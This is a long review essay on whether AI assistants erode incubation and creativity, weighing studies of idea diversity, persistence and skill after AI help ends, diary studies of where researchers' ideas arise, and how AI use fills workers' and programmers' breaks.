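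In a second experiment by Maier and colleagues, 640 people proposed cheap products for students. Questions and rewriting each raised quality by about half a standard deviation, and questions again led to more diverse ideas than a single rewrite. But this time, people who received suggestions or used an ordinary chatbot had more diverse ideas than the question group. An AI that developed ideas in two rounds, letting the person choose between its proposals, led to about as much diversity as questions did. The safest conclusion is that letting an AI rewrite an idea in one go makes a group's ideas more alike, and that there are several ways to avoid this effect.

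Questions also took the most effort, and people may not choose them voluntarily. In *AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation*, Koch, Liao and Casiez (2026) propose building the effort into the tool. For example, an assistant could withhold its output until a designer had committed to a direction, or ask why the designer was rejecting an idea. They report no experiment testing the proposal. They describe these moments as structured pauses, but a person explaining a decision is still working on the problem. Like the "incubation mode", such pauses might improve preparation without providing any incubation.

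### Asking for a method instead of ideas

Brian Uzzi, a professor at Northwestern University's business school, recommends asking an AI how to think about a problem rather than what to think. Kellogg Insight's *When It Comes to Creativity, AI Doesn't Always Have the Answer* (2026) describes how he tried this in class. Students had four minutes to list ten words as different from one another as possible. Those who started from an AI's list usually stopped after about a minute, having changed only a few words. When students asked for a method, the AI told them to choose ten broad categories, such as science and art, and take one word from each. Uzzi says people's scores "skyrocket" with this method.

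Choosing the categories first plausibly works because it keeps a person who has just thought of "cat" from going straight to "dog". The words the AI tends to produce never appear, so different people can use the same method and still end up with different lists. Similarly, Ruth could ask the assistant how to investigate a detector that works on one subject and fails on another. A sensible reply would suggest listing every way the two sets of data differ and testing each one. She might well list tone, even though the assistant had never mentioned it.

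Little published evidence supports the advice. Kellogg Insight doesn't report how many students used the method or how they scored. It cites *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) as the research behind the class. That study compared word lists from about 10,000 people with hundreds of thousands of lists from language models. People and models scored about the same on average, but the best people beat the models. Telling a model to answer as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered its scores. The abstract doesn't describe a group of people who asked an AI for a method, so the study supports Uzzi's view of what models produce but not his advice.

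A fair test would also need a group that learned the same method from a teacher or a printed sheet. If that group did equally well, the benefit would come from the method, and people could learn it once and then stop asking the AI for help.

In the nearest thing to a randomised test, *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2024) assigned 1,100 people to an AI that gave direct answers, an AI that coached them on how to approach the task, or no AI. Maier and colleagues note that the participants read prepared lists of ideas or cues and did not converse with a model. They report that both ideas and strategies could raise scores while people had them, but the experiment was mainly designed to test how people did after the help ended.

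### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people a break from the problem. Huang and colleagues cite five studies that vary when AI enters the work, but they don't describe any of them as varying breaks. It appears that no one has yet run the four-group test, which would compare people with and without a break, and with and without AI.

All four groups would spend the same time on the same problem, and people with an assistant could use it whenever they were working. Judges who didn't know which group each idea came from would score the ideas for originality, and the researchers would also measure how much the ideas varied within each group.

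Earlier averages show what the results might look like. Suppose a break is worth 0.39 standard deviations to people without AI, and AI is worth 0.27 to people without a break, as Holzner and colleagues estimated for creative performance. If people working alone without a break score 0, the possible results are:

| | No break | Break |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | 0.39 |
| With AI, if the break keeps its full value | 0.27 | 0.66 |
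| With AI, if the break loses half its value | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| With AI, if the break loses all its value | 0.27 | 0.27 |

These figures are only illustrative because they come from different people doing different tasks. But they show that whether AI erodes incubation is a separate question from whether it helps. In the last row, AI users do better than people who work alone without a break, but worse than those who work alone with one. In the row where the break keeps its full value, combining AI with a break works best.

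To measure erosion, the researchers would work out how much the break helped people without AI, and subtract how much it helped people with it. This comparison combines four averages, each with its own random error, so it needs many more people than a simple comparison of two groups. With *n* people in each group and scores in standard deviations, its standard error is √(4/*n*). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *δ* with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, *δ* has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

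*n* = 4 × 2.8² / *δ*²

If AI removes the whole benefit of the break, *δ* is 0.39 and the experiment needs about 206 people in each of its four groups, or about 825 in all. If AI halves the benefit, *δ* is 0.195 and the experiment needs about 825 per group, or 3,300 in all. Showing that a break helps people without AI would take only about 103 people in each of two groups. The 0.39 estimate may be too high. If the true value is 0.253, the bottom of the estimate's confidence interval, the experiment would need about 490 people per group to detect a complete loss of the benefit and about 1,960 to detect a halving.

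Huang and colleagues had about 30 teams per schedule, and Maier and colleagues had just under 100 people per group in their main experiment. With samples of either size, researchers could easily miss even a complete loss of the incubation benefit, so a researcher who added a break to one of these designs and found no erosion would learn very little.

The experiment would need far fewer people if each person worked under all four conditions, with a different problem each time. If a person's scores on different problems correlate at 0.5, about 103 people in total would be enough to detect a complete loss. But the conditions might affect one another. Someone who had just worked with an AI might approach the next problem the way it had suggested, and someone who had guessed the purpose of the break might spend it thinking about the problem.

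A large experiment of this kind could show whether a break still helps people who use AI. But because the researchers would decide who took a break, it couldn't show whether people with constant access to an assistant would take one on their own.

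## Experiments on unaided thinking after AI help ends

A large experiment on breaks would show whether incubation still works for people who have an AI assistant, but not what happens once the assistant is gone. "Erode" suggests a lasting loss, which researchers can detect only by taking the AI away and testing people on their own.

People who score low after AI help ends may have lost ability, or they may just have improved less than people who worked alone. Suppose two people both score 50 on a task. One practises alone and reaches 70, while the other practises with an AI and reaches 55. The AI user is 15 points behind but has still improved. Erosion would be a lasting fall below 50. Many experiments compare AI users only with people who worked alone, so they can't distinguish a smaller gain from a loss.

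### Answers and coaching

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments whose planned analyses they had registered in advance. In one, 460 people listed creative uses for three everyday objects, with two minutes for each. Some worked alone, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

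People who had seen ideas were about as original in the final round as people who had worked alone. People who had seen strategies were less original (*p* = 0.009), as scored by a language model trained on human ratings. Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's list and across the group.

In the other experiment, 640 people solved word puzzles by finding one word that fits with three others. For the first three puzzles, some people saw GPT-4o's answer, some saw a list of words associated with each clue, and some had no help. After playing Snake for a minute, everyone tried two more puzzles alone. The success rate of people who had seen the lists was 10.6 percentage points lower than that of people who had no help (95% CI 2.7 to 18.6), while people who had seen answers did not differ significantly from those who had no help. The analysis appears to treat each person's two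 puzzles as independent results, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

Coaching did not protect people's own thinking better than direct answers did, as one might have expected it to. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the guidance gave people too much to take in and disrupted the moment of insight. People may also have practised less because they spent time reading advice, since those who saw strategies listed fewer uses during the aided rounds. The advice was a fixed text that appeared after five seconds whether or not anyone wanted it, so a coach that responded to each person might do better.

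Still, the result gives reason to doubt that asking an AI for a method, as Uzzi recommends, will leave people better at thinking alone. People who had just read 21 strategies did worse without them, even though a strategy should be easier to reuse on a new object than a list of ideas about an old one. However, six minutes of help with brick-style tasks is a very brief test of constant AI use.

### A week with ChatGPT

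In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 61 university students. Each day for a week, the students listed uses for an object and proposed new features for a product. Nobody had AI on the first or last day. On the five days in between, 31 students used ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Thirty days later, the researchers tested everyone again by asking for uses for a sponge.

The ChatGPT users did better on most measures while they had it. On day 7, without it, they were no longer significantly ahead on most measures, and the researchers conclude that their creativity had returned to its starting level. But they did no worse than the students who never had ChatGPT. The former users' average novelty score for uses was 17.6, compared with 13.0 for the others (*p* = 0.053), and raters found their product ideas slightly more useful. For day 30, the researchers report no difference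 in creativity, although one of their tables shows the former users significantly ahead on novelty. The individual results therefore don't support the claim in their abstract that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run."

On day 30, the students in the ChatGPT group listed uses that were more similar to one another than those listed by the other group. Their average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.33, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The two groups had been almost equal on day 1. This suggests that the homogenization seen while people use AI can continue after they stop, perhaps because the students had learned the kinds of answer that ChatGPT tends to give.

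However, the gap in similarity averaged 0.13 while students had ChatGPT, shrank to 0.03 on day 7 and then grew to 0.06 on day 30. An effect of past AI use shouldn't double during a month without further sessions. The day 30 result also comes from a single object, and similarity varied widely between objects, from 0.30 to 0.48 among students who never used ChatGPT in the experiment. The final test was a follow-up survey, so the researchers probably had less control over whether students used AI to answer it.

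The small number of students makes the gap harder to judge. Thirty-one people form 465 pairs, and one unusual student affects the similarity scores of 30 of them. A test that treated the pairs as independent would greatly exaggerate the precision of the result, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues don't explain how their test dealt with this. Kumar and colleagues also found that similarity persisted, but only after people were given strategies, not after they were given lists of ideas. Lasting homogenization is therefore plausible, but the finding needs a larger replication.

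### Giving up sooner

Neither experiment measured how long people would keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did, in three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants worked through a series of problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried the same three final problems alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

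| Problems | People analysed | Solved: after AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in the first row are probably too large because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people who were working alone but only 6 who had AI. People who struggled with fractions could stay in the AI group by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on three easy problems given before anyone had AI, which removed about 12 per cent of each group. This makes it the most trustworthy of the three experiments. It found a small drop in problems solved (*d* = −0.20, *p* = 0.019) and no significant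 rise in skipping (*p* = 0.24).

The two measures also overlap, because a skipped problem can't count as solved. In each experiment, the gap in skipping was about half the gap in solving. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap in solving, and the rest came from wrong answers.

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group described how they had used it. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, close to the results of people who never had AI. Because people chose how to use the AI, these differences don't establish that asking for hints is safe or that asking for answers is harmful.

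But people chose how to use the AI, and the groups seem to have differed from the start. The 37 people who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had access. Neither group had AI help, so the AI can't have caused most of that gap. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions, and the three problems at the start were too easy to show it. The same could be true of people who asked for hints. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, which randomly assigned people to get answers or guidance, the people who got guidance did worse.

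Persistence matters for incubation because breaks tend to help more after longer preparation. If Ruth became used to instant answers, she might abandon her next faulty detector after an hour, before she had learned enough for a walk to help much. This link is an inference, since none of these experiments gave people a break and then returned them to the same problem. Skipping a fraction problem permanently is also different from leaving a problem until tomorrow. Poincaré had one of his insights after giving up in disgust, but he had already worked on the questions for some time. AI would harm incubation in this way only if it made researchers stop before they had done enough work, and a slight increase in skipped arithmetic is weak evidence that it does.

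### Contrast, practice and stakes

People may do badly just after losing an AI because ordinary work now feels slow. Liu, Christian and colleagues propose that people who see an AI finish tasks in seconds start to expect that speed. If so, the effect might disappear within an hour of working alone, but these experiments tested people immediately. In the second experiment, people without AI also had a sidebar that vanished before the final problems, but it held only solutions they had already seen, so losing it can't have disrupted them much. A better comparison would give one group very easy problems, or a printed answer sheet, before the same test.

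Contrast can't explain results that appear weeks later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used an unrestricted chatbot to study scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods, presumably because they had learned less in the first place.

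Missed practice is a likely explanation for many of these results. While people in the AI group copied answers, the others practised fractions. Those who asked for answers also did worse on the final problems than on the pretest, but the final problems were harder, so the drop may not be a real loss. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues that found the same pattern in about 1,000 high-school students. Students with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the others during mathematics practice, but 17 per cent worse on an exam without it.

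Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured skill before and after AI help, so a smaller gain can be told apart from a loss. They had 124 people arrange objects in an order that satisfied a set of clues. For 20 minutes in the middle, some people could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged. They lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request, and a solved puzzle earned one point. By the end, people who never had the AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The gain was 1.66 for people who lost 0.18 points per request and 1.32 for those who lost 0.1. Every group improved, so the AI at most slowed their learning, and even the largest difference between groups could easily be due to chance. People who spent more of their time thinking before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests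 made no clear difference.

What people do before they see the AI's answer may matter in writing too. In *Borrowed or kept?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to three groups. One group was told to adopt an AI's essay with minimal changes, another had to write down their own position and an outline before using the AI, and the third wrote without AI. Fifteen to twenty minutes later, everyone wrote another essay without AI. The adopters' reasoning was slightly worse than that of the group that had worked without AI from the start (*d* = −0.28), while the people who had begun with their own outline did no worse than that group. The adopters had spent almost exactly as long on their first essay as the people without AI, so a shorter session can't explain the result. But the people who wrote outlines also had to compare, judge and rewrite, and the experiment doesn't show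 which of these steps protected them.

If missed practice is the main cause, experienced researchers are less likely to lose skills they already have, but they could still learn less about a new problem. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin had professional programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, and those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it. If an agent examined all of Ruth's failed cases for her, she wouldn't forget how to build detectors. But she might know less about those failures, and she would need that knowledge during a break.

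Low stakes could also make people careless once the AI is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers, so someone annoyed at losing the AI had little reason to keep trying. Wu and colleagues paid a bonus for each puzzle people solved in the final phase. People who had been able to buy cheap help were as accurate as the others in that phase but took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had AI.

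*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) offered larger rewards and found no harm. The researchers gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose, with or without an AI, and paid up to about $18 for good work. They then asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and recall some facts without AI. People with less education did slightly better if they had used AI earlier (0.17 standard deviations), and people with more education did about the same either way. However, the questions were about the case they had just finished, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it, which is easier than solving a new problem.

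Even among people who had asked the AI for a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task did much better afterwards than those who finished quickly. Again, people chose how long to spend, so this could reflect differences in motivation. But the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that effort matters more than how often people ask for help.

A board-game experiment also found no clear harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played with AI help held 0.25 more discs per game when playing alone than people who had never had help (95% CI −0.58 to 1.09). Together, the experiments show that AI can leave people worse at the next similar task, usually by a small amount and mostly when it has done the work for them. They don't show that people lose an existing ability to think of original ideas.

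### Why no trial has followed scientists for years

The most relevant trial would randomly assign established scientists to work with or without AI and follow their careers for ten years. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth, who writes about AI tools in science, argues that such studies will probably never exist. His main concern is writing, which he thinks can expose gaps in a scientist's reasoning. He argues that nobody could assign enough established scientists either to write their own grant applications or to hand them to AI, and then follow them for that long.

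One difficulty is keeping people from using AI, even in short experiments. Cruces and colleagues estimate that 13 per cent of the people they told to work without AI used it anyway during a session of about 20 minutes. Liu, Guo and colleagues flagged 69 of the 328 people in their group without AI, or 21 per cent, for signs of using it. Scientists in a ten-year experiment would have much more time to break the rules, and competition for jobs and grants would give them much stronger reasons to do so.

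Cheating of this kind makes a real effect harder to detect. A trial would need about 392 scientists in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the drop in the better fractions experiment. If half the scientists in the group without AI secretly used it as much as the group with AI, the difference would shrink to 0.1, and each group would need about 1,570. The AI models would also change many times before the trial ended, so its result might describe tools that nobody used any more.

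Asking scientists whether AI has harmed their thinking wouldn't fill the gap because, as Requarth points out, people are poor judges of which struggles teach them something. In one experiment, people learned to recognise painters' styles much better when different painters' works were mixed together than when they studied one painter at a time, yet 78 per cent thought that studying one at a time had worked as well or better. Requarth doubts that expertise in a science makes anyone better at judging this. He thinks that, to a researcher who is stuck, being tired and being close to discovering a flaw in an argument feel the same until afterwards.

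Studies of working professionals can follow real habits, but without random assignment they can't isolate the cause. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas in 22.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. This is some of the only evidence about experts, and it is worrying, but the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Spotting a growth is also a different skill from thinking of a hypothesis.

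Single-session experiments can miss habits that take months to form. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports on a study of pupils who used AI for homework. Their exam results had barely fallen after a month, but the drop in mathematics reached 22 per cent after six months and then levelled off. The researchers contrast this with Bastani and colleagues' trial, where harm appeared within one 90-minute session, and attribute the difference to the tools. The trial's AI already had the homework questions, while the pupils had to work out how to use a general assistant. Liu, Christian and colleagues also loaded each problem and its solution into their AI, so participants could get an answer by typing a single word. Short experiments like these may exaggerate how much people rely on AI at first, and they can't show whether people later become more dependent or learn to use it more carefully.

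For creative work, the long-term question is still open. *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* (Gupta and Shabista, 2026) presents the loss of people's ability to generate ideas as a hypothesis and suggests ways to test it. A trial lasting weeks would be more practical than one lasting a decade. Researchers who use AI every day could agree to give it up for two weeks, with those who stop first chosen at random. Everyone could work alone on a new problem at the start and end of the two weeks. If those who stopped did badly at first but caught up by the end, the cause would probably be contrast or habit. If people who had used AI for years were still struggling after two weeks without it, a lost or missing skill would be more likely.

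## Where researchers' ideas arise and whether AI fills the pauses

Diaries and workplace studies can show what people do during unscheduled breaks. If constant AI use makes researchers miss ideas by removing incubation, then researchers should get worthwhile ideas while away from a problem, and AI should be filling the time when those ideas used to come.

### Ideas away from the desk

*When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) reports two diary studies, one with 45 physicists and 53 professional writers and the other with 27 physicists and 60 writers. The researchers recruited the physicists through an institute for theoretical physics in California, and the writers were mainly screenwriters. Every night for two weeks in the first study and one week in the second, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one. They also selected from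 short lists what they had been doing and thinking about when the idea came to them.

Gable and colleagues counted people as mind wandering only if they were both doing something unrelated to work, such as paying a bill, and thinking about something unrelated to the problem. By that definition, 19.9 per cent of the ideas in the first study and 19.2 per cent in the second came during mind wandering.

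The two professions differed in what they were doing when their ideas came:

| Activity when the idea came | Physicists (first study, second study) | Writers (first study, second study) |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the project | 60%, 66% | 55%, 54% |
| Working on something else | 21%, 22% | 10%, 13% |
| Doing something unrelated to work | 19%, 12% | 35%, 33% |

Gable and colleagues counted an idea as arising during mind wandering only if it came outside work, so the physicists' share was at most 19 per cent in the first study and 12 per cent in the second. They write that physicists and writers alike had about 20 per cent of their ideas this way, but the writers raised the combined average.

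Physicists had just over a fifth of their ideas while working on a different problem. Gable and colleagues classed these ideas as "on task", but Wallas would have credited at least some of them to incubation, since he recommended leaving one problem to work on another. For physicists, switching projects may have been at least as useful as stopping work.

Participants rated each idea for creativity and importance the same night, and again three or six months later. Ideas from mind wandering scored about the same as the others both times. In the first study, the difference in creativity ratings the same night was 0.02 points on a seven-point scale (95% CI −0.29 to 0.26). Because the ideas that occurred away from work were about as good as the rest, losing them would matter if nothing replaced them.

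Ideas came during mind wandering more often when people had been stuck. In the first study, 26 per cent of ideas about problems at an impasse came this way, compared with 14 per cent of ideas about problems on which people were making steady progress. The figures in the second study were 20 and 9 per cent. This fits the laboratory explanations in which a break helps people let go of a wrong approach. But in both studies at least 74 per cent of ideas about stuck problems came on task, and the diary didn't record whether an idea ended the impasse.

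That comparison leaves out ideas for new projects. Based on the published totals, roughly a third of those ideas came during mind wandering in the first study and about 40 per cent in the second, both higher than the shares for problems people were stuck on. If Ruth fills her evenings with questions about her detector, she may lose more ideas about what to study next than ideas about the detector.

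### What a nightly diary can show

By bedtime, a person may easily remember being in a supermarket when an idea came, but not what they were thinking about just before. People who believe that good ideas come on walks may also be better at remembering the ideas they had on walks. Gable and colleagues also considered whether an idea that arrives by surprise could make people mistakenly think they had been stuck. The link between mind wandering and impasses remained after they controlled for whether an idea had felt like an "aha" moment.

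The share of ideas that people have while their minds wander is also hard to interpret without knowing how they spent their time. Suppose a physicist spends half of her waking hours off work and thinking about other things, and has a fifth of her ideas then. She has ideas four times as often during the other half. An evening hour spent working with an AI could therefore produce more ideas than the hour of mind wandering it replaced, although an extra hour of work at the end of a long day is probably less productive than an average one. Gable and colleagues acknowledge that mind wandering may be a less efficient source of ideas than work.

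The diaries are therefore fairly good evidence that creative professionals have some of their best ideas away from work. They can't show that being away caused those ideas, and laboratory experiments that increased mind wandering mostly haven't made people more creative. Gable and colleagues submitted their paper in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so their results can only be a baseline for studying what AI has changed.

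### Office workers

The best evidence that AI fills pauses comes from Ranganathan and Ye's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026). From April to December 2025, they studied a US technology company with about 200 employees. They observed people at work two days a week, followed internal messages and conducted more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but didn't require anyone to use them.

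Many employees prompted AI during lunch, in meetings or while a file loaded. Some sent a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away. Prompting felt more like chatting than working, so it spread easily into evenings and early mornings. Some employees realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Ye told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley's business school that people were enthusiastic about the moments of prompting, but sometimes felt stretched and less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole.

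Ranganathan and Ye watched this happen over eight months, which makes their account more convincing than a survey. But they describe the research as still in progress, and it covers one company with no comparison group. They don't report how many pauses people took before and after they started using AI. Office workers were already reading email over lunch, so some of the prompts probably replaced other interruptions rather than rest.

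They also didn't measure incubation or originality. They didn't record what the lunchtime prompts were about, so they couldn't know whether those prompts disturbed incubation. An engineer who asks about a holiday rota over lunch is still taking a break from her engineering problem. Employees also kept several tasks going at once, which could help if it took their minds off a problem they were stuck on. But they checked the AI's output often, and each check would return their attention to the task they had left.

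A randomised experiment suggests that AI can give people more room for breaks. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity*, studied 250 non-managerial employees at a technology consulting firm in China. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *AI boosts worker creativity only if they use specific thinking strategies*. For about a week, some employees, chosen at random, had ChatGPT accounts and the others did not. Supervisors who didn't know who had an account rated each employee's creativity, and two outside judges scored the employees' suggestions for protecting privacy in a digital office.

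Employees with ChatGPT generally got higher creativity ratings, but the benefit was clear only among those who said they monitored their own thinking closely, by planning their tasks, checking their progress and changing their approach if it wasn't working. With ChatGPT, these employees also reported better access to knowledge and more chances to take mental breaks or switch between hard and easy tasks. The paper's supplement shows the same pattern for each of the four questions about these resources. Employees who reported more of these resources got higher creativity ratings.

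The researchers randomised access to ChatGPT but not breaks, so the breaks may not have contributed to the higher ratings. The employees also reported their own thinking habits in a survey. According to Dolan, they took it at the end of the week, when having ChatGPT could already have affected their answers.

The two workplace studies can both be right, because workers may have the chance to take a break and not take it. One engineer told Ranganathan and Ye that people expect AI to save them time, but "you just work the same amount or even more." A week may be too short for that habit to form. There is reasonable evidence that AI fills office workers' pauses, but only at one company. Neither study shows that losing those pauses kept anyone from having an idea.

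### Programmers

Coding agents also create pauses, because programmers have to wait for them to finish. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, though watching often felt like a waste of time. Eleven said they switched to other work, and seven said they turned to their phones or social media.

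Switching tasks didn't fully free their attention, because an agent might finish, get stuck or ask a question at any moment, so they had to keep it in mind. If a break helps by moving attention off a problem, a wait like this may provide only part of the benefit. The waits were also short. In a later experiment by Pu and colleagues, a typical wait lasted 76 seconds, about a third of the four-minute break in the brick experiment.

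In that experiment, 16 people used agents to make short videos or simple web tools. They worked once with the ordinary interface and once with an added side chat, which could read the agent's work, point out decisions it had made and suggest other directions. People spent 35 per cent of their waiting time in other browser tabs without the side chat, and 13 per cent with it. They felt that they made more progress and considered more alternatives with the side chat, but their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale.

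Pu and colleagues didn't have anyone judge the finished videos and tools, so it is unclear whether the extra alternatives led to better work. Planning the next step is a sensible use of a wait for a person with plenty of ideas, but if someone is at an impasse, the side chat would fill the one moment when they might have stopped thinking about the problem. Pu and colleagues accept that some waits are better left empty, and note that short breaks can help people sustain attention.

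Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*) asked 48 people, mostly software engineers, to rate how well various statements described their programming with and without AI. On a five-point scale, the average rating for entering a deep focus in which time passes unnoticed was 4.25 without AI and 3.02 with it. With AI, the average was higher for switching between tasks (3.96, compared with 3.40 without) and lower for talking through problems with colleagues (3.06, compared with 4.00).

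Mali and colleagues suggest that waiting for AI tools breaks people's focus, but they didn't test this. If they are right, AI adds pauses to programming and takes away long stretches of unbroken work, which would threaten preparation more than incubation. Fewer conversations with colleagues could also mean fewer chance remarks that help someone who is stuck. The ratings for coming up with new algorithms fell only slightly, from 3.48 to 3.21, and the survey was too small to tell whether that fall was real.

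Respondents gave both ratings side by side and partly from memory, so they may have exaggerated the contrast or felt nostalgic about how they used to work. Opinions about AI can also influence answers like these. Nine other people, who had never programmed with AI, answered the same questions and expected programming with AI to be worse by an average of 1.27 points across all the statements, while people who had used it reported a drop of 0.48.

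Saghi and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recording their 20 programmers at work. When the programmers could use GitHub Copilot, they generated ideas less often and for less time. They also had fewer "aha" moments, which the researchers counted only if the programmer confirmed them. Tasks took about 14 minutes on average with Copilot and about 18 without it, but the researchers report that the programmers didn't use the time they saved for creative thinking.

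They had little reason to do so in the experiment, because each task ended when the programmer had finished a solution. The experiment also couldn't detect a loss of incubation, because Saghi and colleagues based their analysis on Wallas's stages but replaced incubation with a conscious stage, idea generation. In Wallas's terms, people who spent less time weighing approaches did less preparation.

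The drop in "aha" moments may also matter less than it seems. In Gable and colleagues' diary study, "aha" ideas scored 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than other ideas for creativity and importance on the night they were recorded, but most of that difference had disappeared months later.

How people used Copilot seems to have mattered. Eight programmers who mainly came up with their own ideas and asked Copilot to write the code had 49 "aha" moments, or about six each. Five others who relied on it at every stage had seven in total. The programmers chose how to work, and some turned to Copilot because they were struggling, so the difference may partly reflect skill. Still, the difference fits with the experiments in which people who let an AI do the work learned less.

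Assisted solutions were also correct more often, 32 out of 40 times compared with 18 out of 40 without AI. On algorithmic problems, which set limits on time or memory, the assisted solutions were more alike. The average distance between two solutions to the same problem was 45 per cent smaller, even after Saghi and colleagues excluded incorrect solutions. That figure comes from the only two problems with enough usable solutions both with and without AI. On more open problems, such as designing a calendar application, they found no reliable difference.

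The claim that AI removes pauses therefore doesn't fit programmers well. Agents give them more short waits, though these may do little for incubation. There is better evidence that AI reduces the focused thinking that should come before a break.

### Researchers

In *CoQuest*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what researchers do while an AI is working. They built a tool that proposes research questions and tested it with 20 current or recent graduate students who study how people use computers. Each request took about 30 seconds. Twelve of the 20 used the waits to examine other questions, and seven of those twelve also started new ones. One participant said that with faster replies they would probably have explored one question at a time.

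People who did something during the waits felt more in control of the tool. They rated the resulting questions slightly lower for novelty, value, surprise and relevance, but none of these differences was significant. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that people who used the waits well got better results, and they suggest slowing AI down on purpose, but their figures support only the feeling of control. The participants were also still working on their assigned topic, so a slower tool would have given them more time to think about it but not a break from it.

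*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes a 2026 pilot study in which 12 applied AI researchers worked with no slack, in three teams that each had 100 minutes to produce a paper. They found AI useful for reviewing literature and refining ideas, but struggled to absorb and check its output before the deadline. Reading AI output could therefore use up some of the time AI saves. But the organisers set the timetable, so the study offers little evidence of how researchers pace their ordinary work.

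Some proposed remedies would not restore incubation. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) recommends that researchers stop at certain decisions to question an AI's contribution and check it against outside evidence. Ranganathan and Ye similarly suggest requiring a counterargument before any major decision. Both ideas could catch mistakes, but like the structured pauses that Koch and colleagues propose, they don't give researchers a break. Ranganathan and Ye's advice to hold back AI notifications until a natural stopping point would do more to protect breaks.

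The claim that AI removes researchers' pauses is mostly an inference. The diaries show that physicists had some good ideas away from work before chatbots existed, and the study of the technology company shows that some office workers now prompt AI during breaks. Nobody appears to have studied whether researchers who use AI every day do the same, or whether they have fewer ideas as a result. Theoretical physicists may guard their thinking time more carefully than employees of a busy company, or they may find it even harder to put down an assistant that can discuss their own problem.

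Repeating the diary study with researchers who use AI would test this directly. Participants could avoid AI outside working hours during randomly chosen weeks and use it freely in the others. Those running the study would need to measure both the number of ideas per day and the share that came during mind wandering, because that share would also fall if AI simply gave people more ideas at their desks.

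Such a study would be feasible. If free use of AI cut the share of ideas from mind wandering from 20 to 10 per cent, about 200 ideas under each condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Gable and colleagues collected 750 ideas from 98 people in two weeks. At that rate, detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent would take roughly 235 people in total keeping diaries for two weeks, because it requires about 900 ideas under each condition. These estimates assume the ideas are independent, so the real numbers could differ somewhat.

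## Comparisons of research ideas from people and from AI

If Ruth uses an AI assistant throughout the walks on which she used to have ideas, the loss to her and her field depends on the ideas the assistant offers instead.

### Scores before and after anyone tries the ideas

The first large comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of software that handles human language) to propose one project each. Every project had to be about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better answers. The AI wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their source. Seventy-nine experts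 then scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which were the AI's.

The AI's proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers'. When Si and colleagues treated each proposal as one data point, the difference was about 0.57 standard deviations (*p* = 0.03). Reviewers rated the AI's proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

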